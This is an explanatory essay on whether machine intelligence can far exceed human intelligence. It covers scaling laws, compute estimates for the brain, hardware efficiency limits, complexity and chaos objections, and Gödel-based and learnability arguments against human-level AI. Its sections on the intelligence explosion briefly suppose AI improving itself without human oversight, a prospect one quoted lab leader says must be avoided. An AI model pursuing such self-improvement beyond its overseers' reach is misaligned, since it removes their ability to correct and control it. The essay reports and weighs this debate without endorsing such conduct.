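# Can machine intelligence far exceed human intelligence? Scaling, its limits and the intelligence explosion debate

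## What scaling is and what the dispute is about

Scaling means improving a machine-learning model by using more computation, more data and more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Together with better training methods, it accounts for most of the progress in artificial intelligence since about 2020, and it has turned the old speculation about whether machines can far exceed human intelligence into a practical question. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still, progress might speed up with no further human effort. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Its extreme form, in which progress becomes much faster and carries AI far past human ability, is called the intelligence explosion. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced that idea in a 1965 article.

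### How a model learns

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models are neural networks, very long chains of simple arithmetic. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes probabilities for what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Models have from millions to over a trillion parameters, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

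The parameters start out random, so the network's first predictions are worthless. In each training step, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. This stage, called pretraining, can run through trillions of tokens.

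Training reduces a model's error, which is called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 1 gives zero. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text, which engineers also call the log-perplexity.

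People usually explain how guessing the next word could lead to something like intelligence by arguing that good guesses need more than grammar. To predict the next line of a worked calculation, it helps to be able to do the calculation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further. He holds that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

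Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, the program does about two operations per parameter to make the network's prediction and four more to work out the nudges. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

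### The scaling law of 2022

A team led by Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow. A formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the results:

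loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

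Each model in the table has ten times the parameters of the one above and is trained on ten times the data, so training it takes a hundred times the compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | – |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |
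| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute yields about half the improvement of the previous one. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 11% to 14%, then 16%, then 17%, and the floor of 1.69 corresponds to a little over 18%. The bottom rows extrapolate far beyond any model in the fit, so they illustrate the shape of the curve and are not a forecast.

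Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula so they could divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan's team had advised spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of the disagreement to the training schedule. Training normally makes smaller adjustments to the parameters toward the end of a run, so a long run has a higher loss at its halfway point than a run planned to stop there. Kaplan's team had used losses from unfinished runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data.

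They then tested the advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

Chinchilla's published constants have held up less well than its advice on dividing a compute budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to 240 data points and found a highly significant difference from the original values as a set, though not for A, B or a individually. The wider dispute should not depend on the second decimal place of E. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the budget advice holds under a range of perturbations.

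The law implies diminishing returns in loss, but not necessarily in skill. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one slip ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 35% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. Steady, modest gains in accuracy per step can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Researchers have argued for years about such "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and present in large ones. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, one side sees real thresholds, while a 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues blamed all-or-nothing scoring, since smoother measures of the same models showed smooth improvement.

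On OpenAI's test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to the overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These figures are below the "floor" of 1.69 because the test set is OpenAI's own computer code, which is easier to predict than prose. Chinchilla needed about half as many bits per byte for code as for web pages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed out in a remark reprinted on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that no theory had predicted the mathematics would come at 0.76. The law forecasts the next model's loss quite well, but it doesn't forecast what that model will be able to do, and most of the dispute is about that.

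### What has changed since

The 2022 rule covers only how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies also pay to run a model after training, and small models are cheaper to run, so developers now train them on far more text than the rule specifies. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or close to 1,900 tokens per parameter.

The constants in the formula also apply to only one training recipe, and recipes improve. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured it by pairing each year's public model design with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the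 compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a combined factor of about 44.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that kind of gain. By these figures, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP with 2025 methods is equivalent to roughly 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP with 2019 methods. This measure is useful for putting hardware and methods on one scale, but it is rough. Patel and Han worked with tiny runs, and they suspect that careful data filtering matters less for big models. They also think better designs mainly helped by making very large runs possible, which a single multiplier doesn't capture.

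The larger change came after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This suits mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked strictly. Developers also began to let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. The research group Epoch AI dates an acceleration in AI capabilities to about the time of these two changes, but notes that they came too close together to separate their effects cleanly.

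Pretraining loss reflected almost none of this progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. On Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of the OpenAI data, pretraining strength barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came from the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. The 2022 formula therefore leaves out most of the progress made from 2023 to 2025.

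Progress in pretraining then sped up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation organisation METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This need not mean that AI was speeding up its own development. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, on larger runs.

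Researchers have not settled whether reinforcement learning follows its own scaling law. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess, first to predict moves from human games and then, through reinforcement learning, to solve puzzles with checkable solutions. Over the range they fitted, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added the same amount to the score, so here too each further gain of that size required ten times as much compute as the last. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

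They also found that on easy puzzles, the later stage mostly made the model more likely to play good moves it already favoured. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. This gives some support to the view that training by trial and error can go beyond imitating humans, but chess puzzles are a favourable test for it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single straight-line law in the video game Craftax and argues against expecting one for arbitrary environments.

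### Two meanings of intelligence

People on both sides of the dispute often mean different things by "intelligence". One meaning is skill, or how well a system performs over a wide range of mental work. Epoch AI measures this by combining scores on many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. The points have no natural unit, so nobody can tell how large an improvement in skill nine points is.

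The other meaning is sample efficiency, or how well a learner picks up new things from a given amount of data. On this measure people look far better than models. Someone who read 300 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would read about 8.4 billion words. Llama 3 8B trained on more than a thousand times that much text.

The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds. Kaplan's team found in 2020 that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so scale itself improves sample efficiency. A trained model can also pick up a task from a handful of examples in its instructions, without any change to its parameters. People disagree about whether training or this later learning should be compared with a person learning a trade, which is why two well-informed people can call the same system brilliant and slow-witted. Below, "intelligence" without qualification means skill.

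### Three claims, and who holds what

As of December 2026, the most capable models work as agents. A surrounding program lets the model write and run code, browse the web, call on other agents and work through long tasks without a person directing each step. These models have gone further than experts had on some famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and have advanced quickly in cybersecurity. But progress is uneven. Epoch AI found an acceleration on its other measures but none on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools.

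What this implies for the future depends on which of three claims is at issue.

1. Machines can match human intelligence, doing the full range of human mental work about as well as capable people do.
2. Machines can far exceed it, outdoing the best people by a wide margin at nearly all of that work.
3. The passage from matching to far exceeding would be fast, taking months or a few years instead of decades.

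Arguments often shift between these claims. A machine that matched people everywhere might still stop improving just above their level. Machines might also end up far beyond us after fifty years of slow, expensive work, which would make the claim about a wide margin true and the claim about speed false. The evidence for each claim differs too. A test made up of questions that experts can answer can show a machine catching up with experts, but it can't measure further progress once the machine gets everything right. The scaling law bears more on speed than on how intelligent machines can become. E is the unpredictability of text, which is not a limit on intelligence, but each step takes a hundred times more compute, so fast progress needs either a great deal more compute or much better methods.

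Some people think machines can far exceed human intelligence and see no barrier near the human level. Others think no amount of scaling can reproduce everything human minds do. Among those who expect machines to go far beyond us, some think self-improving AI would set off an intelligence explosion, while others expect self-improvement to stay gradual. The leading laboratories take the possibility of an explosion seriously. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training methods, with help from AI, could come as early as 2027, and Kaplan writes that recursive self-improvement without human oversight is something "we must avoid".

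Much of the dispute is about things people can at least try to measure. One is whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at doing it. Another is whether a huge number of AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. Data, electricity and money could also run short. And a laboratory that believes in scaling still has to decide whether to buy computing now or wait until the same money buys more.

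## The case that machines can far exceed human intelligence

The argument that machines can far exceed human intelligence begins with the human brain, which evolved under tight limits on size, energy and speed. Computers don't share most of those limits, which weakens the assumption that intelligence peaks near the human level. This doesn't prove that anyone will build a far more intelligent machine, because someone still has to find the software.

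The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, writes in a passage collected on the website organism.earth that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". On this view, we filled that niche because we got there first. Our ancestors' brains tripled in size over about 2.5 million years, while civilisation has taken a few thousand. If brains improve that slowly and civilisation starts soon after they become good enough, the first species to start one will be barely intelligent enough to do so. The argument doesn't establish the upper limit of intelligence, but it gives us no reason to think we are near it.

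### What holds a brain back

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, attributes the limit on human brain size to wiring. Hofman doubts the common explanation that the limit is set by the mother's pelvis, which a baby's skull has to fit through. Heat and blood supply also seem unlikely to stop growth until the brain reaches at least ten times its present size.

If every unit in a network has its own connection to every other, U units need U × (U − 1) connections. Ten units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. Brains need fewer because they mostly link neighbouring units, but long-range wiring still takes up a larger share of bigger brains. It fills 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's, and would fill about half the brain of a hypothetical primate with a brain volume of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Signals also take longer to travel along longer wires. In Hofman's model,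 processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a modern human brain, and brains larger than that are less efficient.

Hofman concludes that human evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. Those limits apply to brains, in which signals travel slowly. The fastest nerve fibres take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, so a machine could be as large as a medium-sized country before the delays between its parts matched those in a brain.

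Unreliable parts, a small genome and a limited food supply also constrained evolution, which, unlike an engineer, could never scrap the design and start again.

### Brain and computer in numbers

The table compares a brain with ordinary computer hardware. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Top rate of operation | about 200 signals a second (one neuron) | 1.83 billion cycles a second (one H100) |
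| Signal speed | up to about 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second (light) |
| Memory | about 1.25 × 10¹² bytes, by Hofman's figure | as much as its owner installs |
| Power | 15 to 20 watts | 700 watts (one H100) |

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, machine components run about ten million times as fast as the brain's and communicate about two million times as fast. This doesn't mean machines think faster by the same ratios, because a chip needs a great many cycles to produce one word, while billions of neurons work at the same time.

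The memory figure is the least certain. Hofman's 1.25 trillion bytes would hold a model of about a trillion parameters at one byte each, so the largest models are already that large. But Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a simulation of a brain, estimated that storing its connection strengths alone would take 10,000 terabytes, which is 8,000 times as much.

The amount of calculation a brain does is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows which of its workings matter for thought. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do every mental task a brain can do, given the right software. A shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this to studying a steel bridge to learn how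 many bricks would be enough to build another one. You may find a number that is certainly enough, but you won't find the smallest number that would do.

Carlsmith's most trusted method estimates the brain's computation by counting signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that this range also covers learning, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling add little, since many are slower or less precise.

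Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can roughly do, and scales up to the whole brain. A network that recognises images needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so that job takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling up requires assuming what share of the brain does this job and how much worse the network is at it than the brain. Carlsmith calls both inputs "very made-up".

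| Method | Estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Count the signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina, treated as a detector of edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from image recognition in the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Compare the brain's internal traffic with that of supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
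| Most that 20 watts could pay for, if each operation erases one bit | 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a machine to match the human brain, and sees a less than 10% chance that it would need more than 10²¹. The estimates span many orders of magnitude, and Carlsmith warns that the experts consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

A single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and sold for about $30,000 in August 2023. If the central estimate is right, hardware that can match the brain's computation has been on sale for years. Companies run their models on far more than one chip, and the models still fail at things people find easy, so either the estimate is too low or hardware wasn't what they lacked. Carlsmith expected the second. His estimate covers running a finished system, and finding one is a separate and possibly much harder task. Training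 a system also takes far more computation than using it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 took about a billion times more computation to train than it needs to classify a picture.

The brain is probably still more energy-efficient than an H100. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does about 35 times more calculation per joule, but if the right figure is 10¹³, the H100 is already ahead. The brain also learns from far less data. Training the final version of Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Epoch AI. An argument for machine superiority therefore has to rest on machines' ability to be larger and use more power than a brain, rather than on their efficiency.

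### Faster, more numerous or better

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. His 2014 book distinguishes three ways a mind could be superhuman.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, an hour's wait would feel like six weeks. This speed is a huge advantage in mathematics or programming, where the work is almost all thinking, and a smaller one in medicine, where trials still have to wait for patients to recover.

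A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together. It helps mainly with jobs that people can split up. A person who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a bit sooner than one would.

The third form, quality superintelligence, can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do algebra and no number of dogs could. It is the form most people picture, and the hardest to reason about, because nobody has a scale on which one mind is twice as good as another.

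Bostrom argues that it may not matter much which form of superintelligence comes first, since each could eventually build the others. A sped-up civilisation of ordinary minds, for example, would have plenty of time to work out how to make better ones. This assumes that better minds are possible and that ordinary minds can design them, which is part of the dispute.

Software has other advantages that people lack, and they require no new discovery about intelligence. Each surgeon takes years to train, but a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as it has chips for. It can also use what one copy learned to train all of them, and it can edit a copy, test it and discard it if the change made it worse. If we could copy our best engineers and their skills overnight, the world would change a great deal, even if no copy were more intelligent than the original.

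However, adding many more researchers may not speed up science much. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* calculated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, arguing that the community can't absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, a physicist, said the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple, but a publishable one a few years later was "insanely hard". Copies of a good researcher would face both problems, though copies that share their memories might find it easier to organise their work.

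### Do hard problems cap what intelligence can gain?

Some critics accept that machines could think faster and in greater numbers but doubt that this would help them much. Their argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In the travelling-salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If a method needs twice as many steps for every city added, a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. If most problems worth solving are like this, a vastly better thinker would get only slightly further than we do.

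The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen discusses two versions of this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The writer Ramez Naam points out that chemistry is still hard to simulate, although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, and he applies the same reasoning to designing minds. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 1.41 times as intelligent as those makers, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematics is so hard that the people who work on it need never worry about losing their jobs.

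Gwern responds to the 70% figure that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam's model also assumes a fixed amount of computing, but an AI or its owner could buy more. Machines could far exceed human intelligence even if their intelligence eventually stopped growing, as long as it stopped well above the human level.

The general argument is more substantial. Gwern breaks it into four steps: most tasks are computationally hard, so anyone can solve only small cases; the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the rest; solving those earns only slightly larger rewards; and such small differences in reward matter little in the long run. Gwern thinks every step is weak.

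The theorems mostly concern methods that must solve every possible case exactly, which almost nobody needs. By 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, and delivery companies plan good routes every day. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that results about the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions put no practical bound on AI or on people. The theory also ignores constant factors, so two agents can face the same exponential growth in computing time while one works a million times faster than the other.

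A small lead can bring a large reward, as a hypothetical game shows. The game is exponentially hard, with each extra move of lookahead taking ten times as much computation, so a machine with a thousand times its opponent's computing power can look only three moves further ahead. If each of those moves adds five percentage points to its chance of winning, it wins 65% of games instead of 50%. It will then win a best-of-25 match 94% of the time and a best-of-101 match about 99.9% of the time. The machine can do this without coming close to solving the game, because it only has to beat its opponent.

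Gwern gives a real example from chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 had a rating of about 3358. Under the standard rating formula, the program has an expected score of 94% per game. If one ignores draws, it has about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

This reply is strongest where being ahead of rivals is enough to win, as in trading, war or a race for a patent. It is weaker where there is no rival to beat. If curing a disease requires a calculation far beyond anyone's reach, being ahead of other laboratories won't produce the cure. The case then depends on approximations and on other ways of reaching the goal, and whether these exist has to be settled problem by problem. Complexity is still a decent guide to which problems are hard, but it is a poor guide to how far a machine could outdo a person, since the same theorems apply to both.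 Machines surpassed people years ago at chess and Go, which are hard in exactly the sense Myhrvold had in mind.

Comparing animals gives another reason to think that extra intelligence matters even with diminishing returns. A fly has about 250,000 neurons, a house mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. The mouse has 284 times as many neurons as the fly but is hardly 284 times as intelligent, and each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before. Even so, humans gained power over cats.

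### Chaos

Chaotic systems are a harder obstacle, because a tiny error in what you know about the present grows until the forecast is worthless. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately adds about twenty days of useful forecast, the time the error takes to double ten more times. Another thousandfold improvement adds another twenty. More thinking cannot remove this limit on what anyone can know.

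Gwern's essay includes one reply from the mathematician John von Neumann, as paraphrased by the physicist Freeman Dyson: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." The idea is that a system which magnifies small errors also magnifies small, well-aimed pushes. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it would fall a minute from now, but can keep it upright with constant small corrections. This kind of control requires fast measurements and a way to push the system, and nobody has managed it with the weather.

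Chaos probably limits some abilities, especially long-range forecasting. Even an AI that could think a million times faster than we do couldn't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. But little mental work depends on forecasting a chaotic system far ahead, and engineers mostly avoid the problem by building things that behave predictably.

### How much room physics leaves

Computers can't improve for ever either. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) gives this minimum as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A 20-watt machine could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary multiplication erases many bits, and Carlsmith estimates that such a machine could reach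 at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with today's circuit designs. That is still about 350,000 times as many operations per joule as an H100 performs.

Chips of the present kind will stall long before then. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated where. CMOS is the technology behind practically all current processors. Their model adds up two costs for each operation:

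energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part is the energy used to flip transistors, and the second is the energy used to charge the wires between them. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible best-case range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They converted this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ on the 16-bit numbers used to rate the H100, which performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. That leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement, with a range of about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold within one standard deviation.

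Wiring is as much of a problem in chips as in brains. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching one bit from memory uses about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), more than thirty times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation.

At recent rates of improvement, starting from the H100 in 2022, the industry would use up the 200-fold gain between the late 2030s and the early 2040s. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives 2.7 years. One of the easier sources of gains, using less precise numbers, is already nearly exhausted.

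Reversible computers, described in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), might go further. One can always reconstruct the inputs of each step from its outputs, so the machine erases nothing and Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to it. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* casts doubt on this approach, partly because conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and signal boosters, which are already reversible. Ho and colleagues leave reversible machines out of their estimate.

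Even without them there is a lot of room, because a machine can be much larger than a brain. AI data centres already drew tens of gigawatts in total by late 2025. If someone can supply one gigawatt to a machine built from H100-class chips, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, ignoring cooling, memory and idle time. At Carlsmith's central guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that equals the computing power of about 1.4 million brains. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, a gigawatt would equal about 290 million. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the figures drop to 14,000 and 2.9 million. If it takes 10²¹, they drop to one or two brains today and about 290 at the limit.

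## The case that human intelligence lies beyond what scaling can reach

The spare computing power won't help if human thought isn't a computation, or if it is one that no training process can find. Critics have argued for each possibility. The oldest argument below rests on a theorem in logic and, if sound, would rule out thinking machines altogether. The argument that has held up best through the events of 2026 claims only that machines need far more experience than people to learn the same thing.

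### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms plus fixed rules for deriving theorems, so that a machine could check every derivation. Let F be any formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to build an arithmetical statement, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G(F), F could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to the opposite of G(F). A consistent F therefore can't prove G(F), which makes G(F) true, since this is what it states.

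Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned this theorem against the idea that the mind is a machine:

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so it is a concrete version of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, the machine can't produce G(F) as a truth.
3. We can see that G(F) is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a variant, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in steps. Suppose a system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, so F is sound too, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that the mathematician is F. The mathematician can therefore see that G(F′) is true, but by Gödel's theorem F′ can't prove it, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concluded that the brain must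 use a physical process that physicists have yet to discover and that no computer can imitate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if either version works, no machine can have all of a human's cognitive abilities, even in principle.

The trouble is in Lucas's third step. We can see that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but F can prove that conditional too, because the reasoning behind it is mechanical. Concluding G(F) itself requires knowing that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F can't prove its own consistency. People would therefore outdo the machine only if they could know that their own reasoning was consistent, and nobody does. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years founding arithmetic on axioms that looked self-evident, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them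 in 1902. Penrose's premise requires soundness, which is stronger than consistency because a sound reasoner never proves anything false.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a shorter reply in 1962, based on the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, yet nobody would conclude from this that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) derives general theorems which imply that the arithmetic Lucas would have to accept is inconsistent. Krajewski also notes that Gödel didn't think his own theorems alone refuted mechanism. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve.

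Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem were valid, it would imply little about performance. A machine could be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence and still outdo every mathematician at everything else. The most famous AI proofs of 2026 were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean is a formal system of the kind Gödel described, and his theorem didn't prevent its use in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

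### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, are happy to treat thinking as a form of computation. Their objection is that nobody could find the right program by learning from data. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reported the claim in plain terms: there will never be enough computing power to create human-level general intelligence with machine learning.

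Their proof imagines an engineer who may use any learning method and can draw examples of situations paired with suitable behaviour. The engineer must produce a program, no longer than some set length, that picks suitable behaviour in new situations noticeably more often than guessing would. The work must also stay manageable, so the number of steps may grow only as some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof then runs like this:

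1. Suppose the engineer has a method that always succeeds.
2. Take a source of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer. Someone guarantees that either a short program gets every answer right, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which.
3. Run the engineer's method on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If it beats the coin, a short program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
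4. The method has now solved the problem quickly. But complexity theorists have shown that this problem is at least as hard as a huge family of others, including the exact travelling-salesman problem, for which almost nobody expects a fast method. So the engineer's method can't exist.

The argument is weak where it says "always". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the abstract and informal introduction discuss human situations and behaviour, but the proof in the appendix lets the examples come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that fails on some contrived source may still work well on human behaviour. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a list of towns is hard in general but easy if all the towns lie along one road.

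To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for any real learning system finding some patterns more readily than others, since those may be the patterns in human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim the opposite result, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

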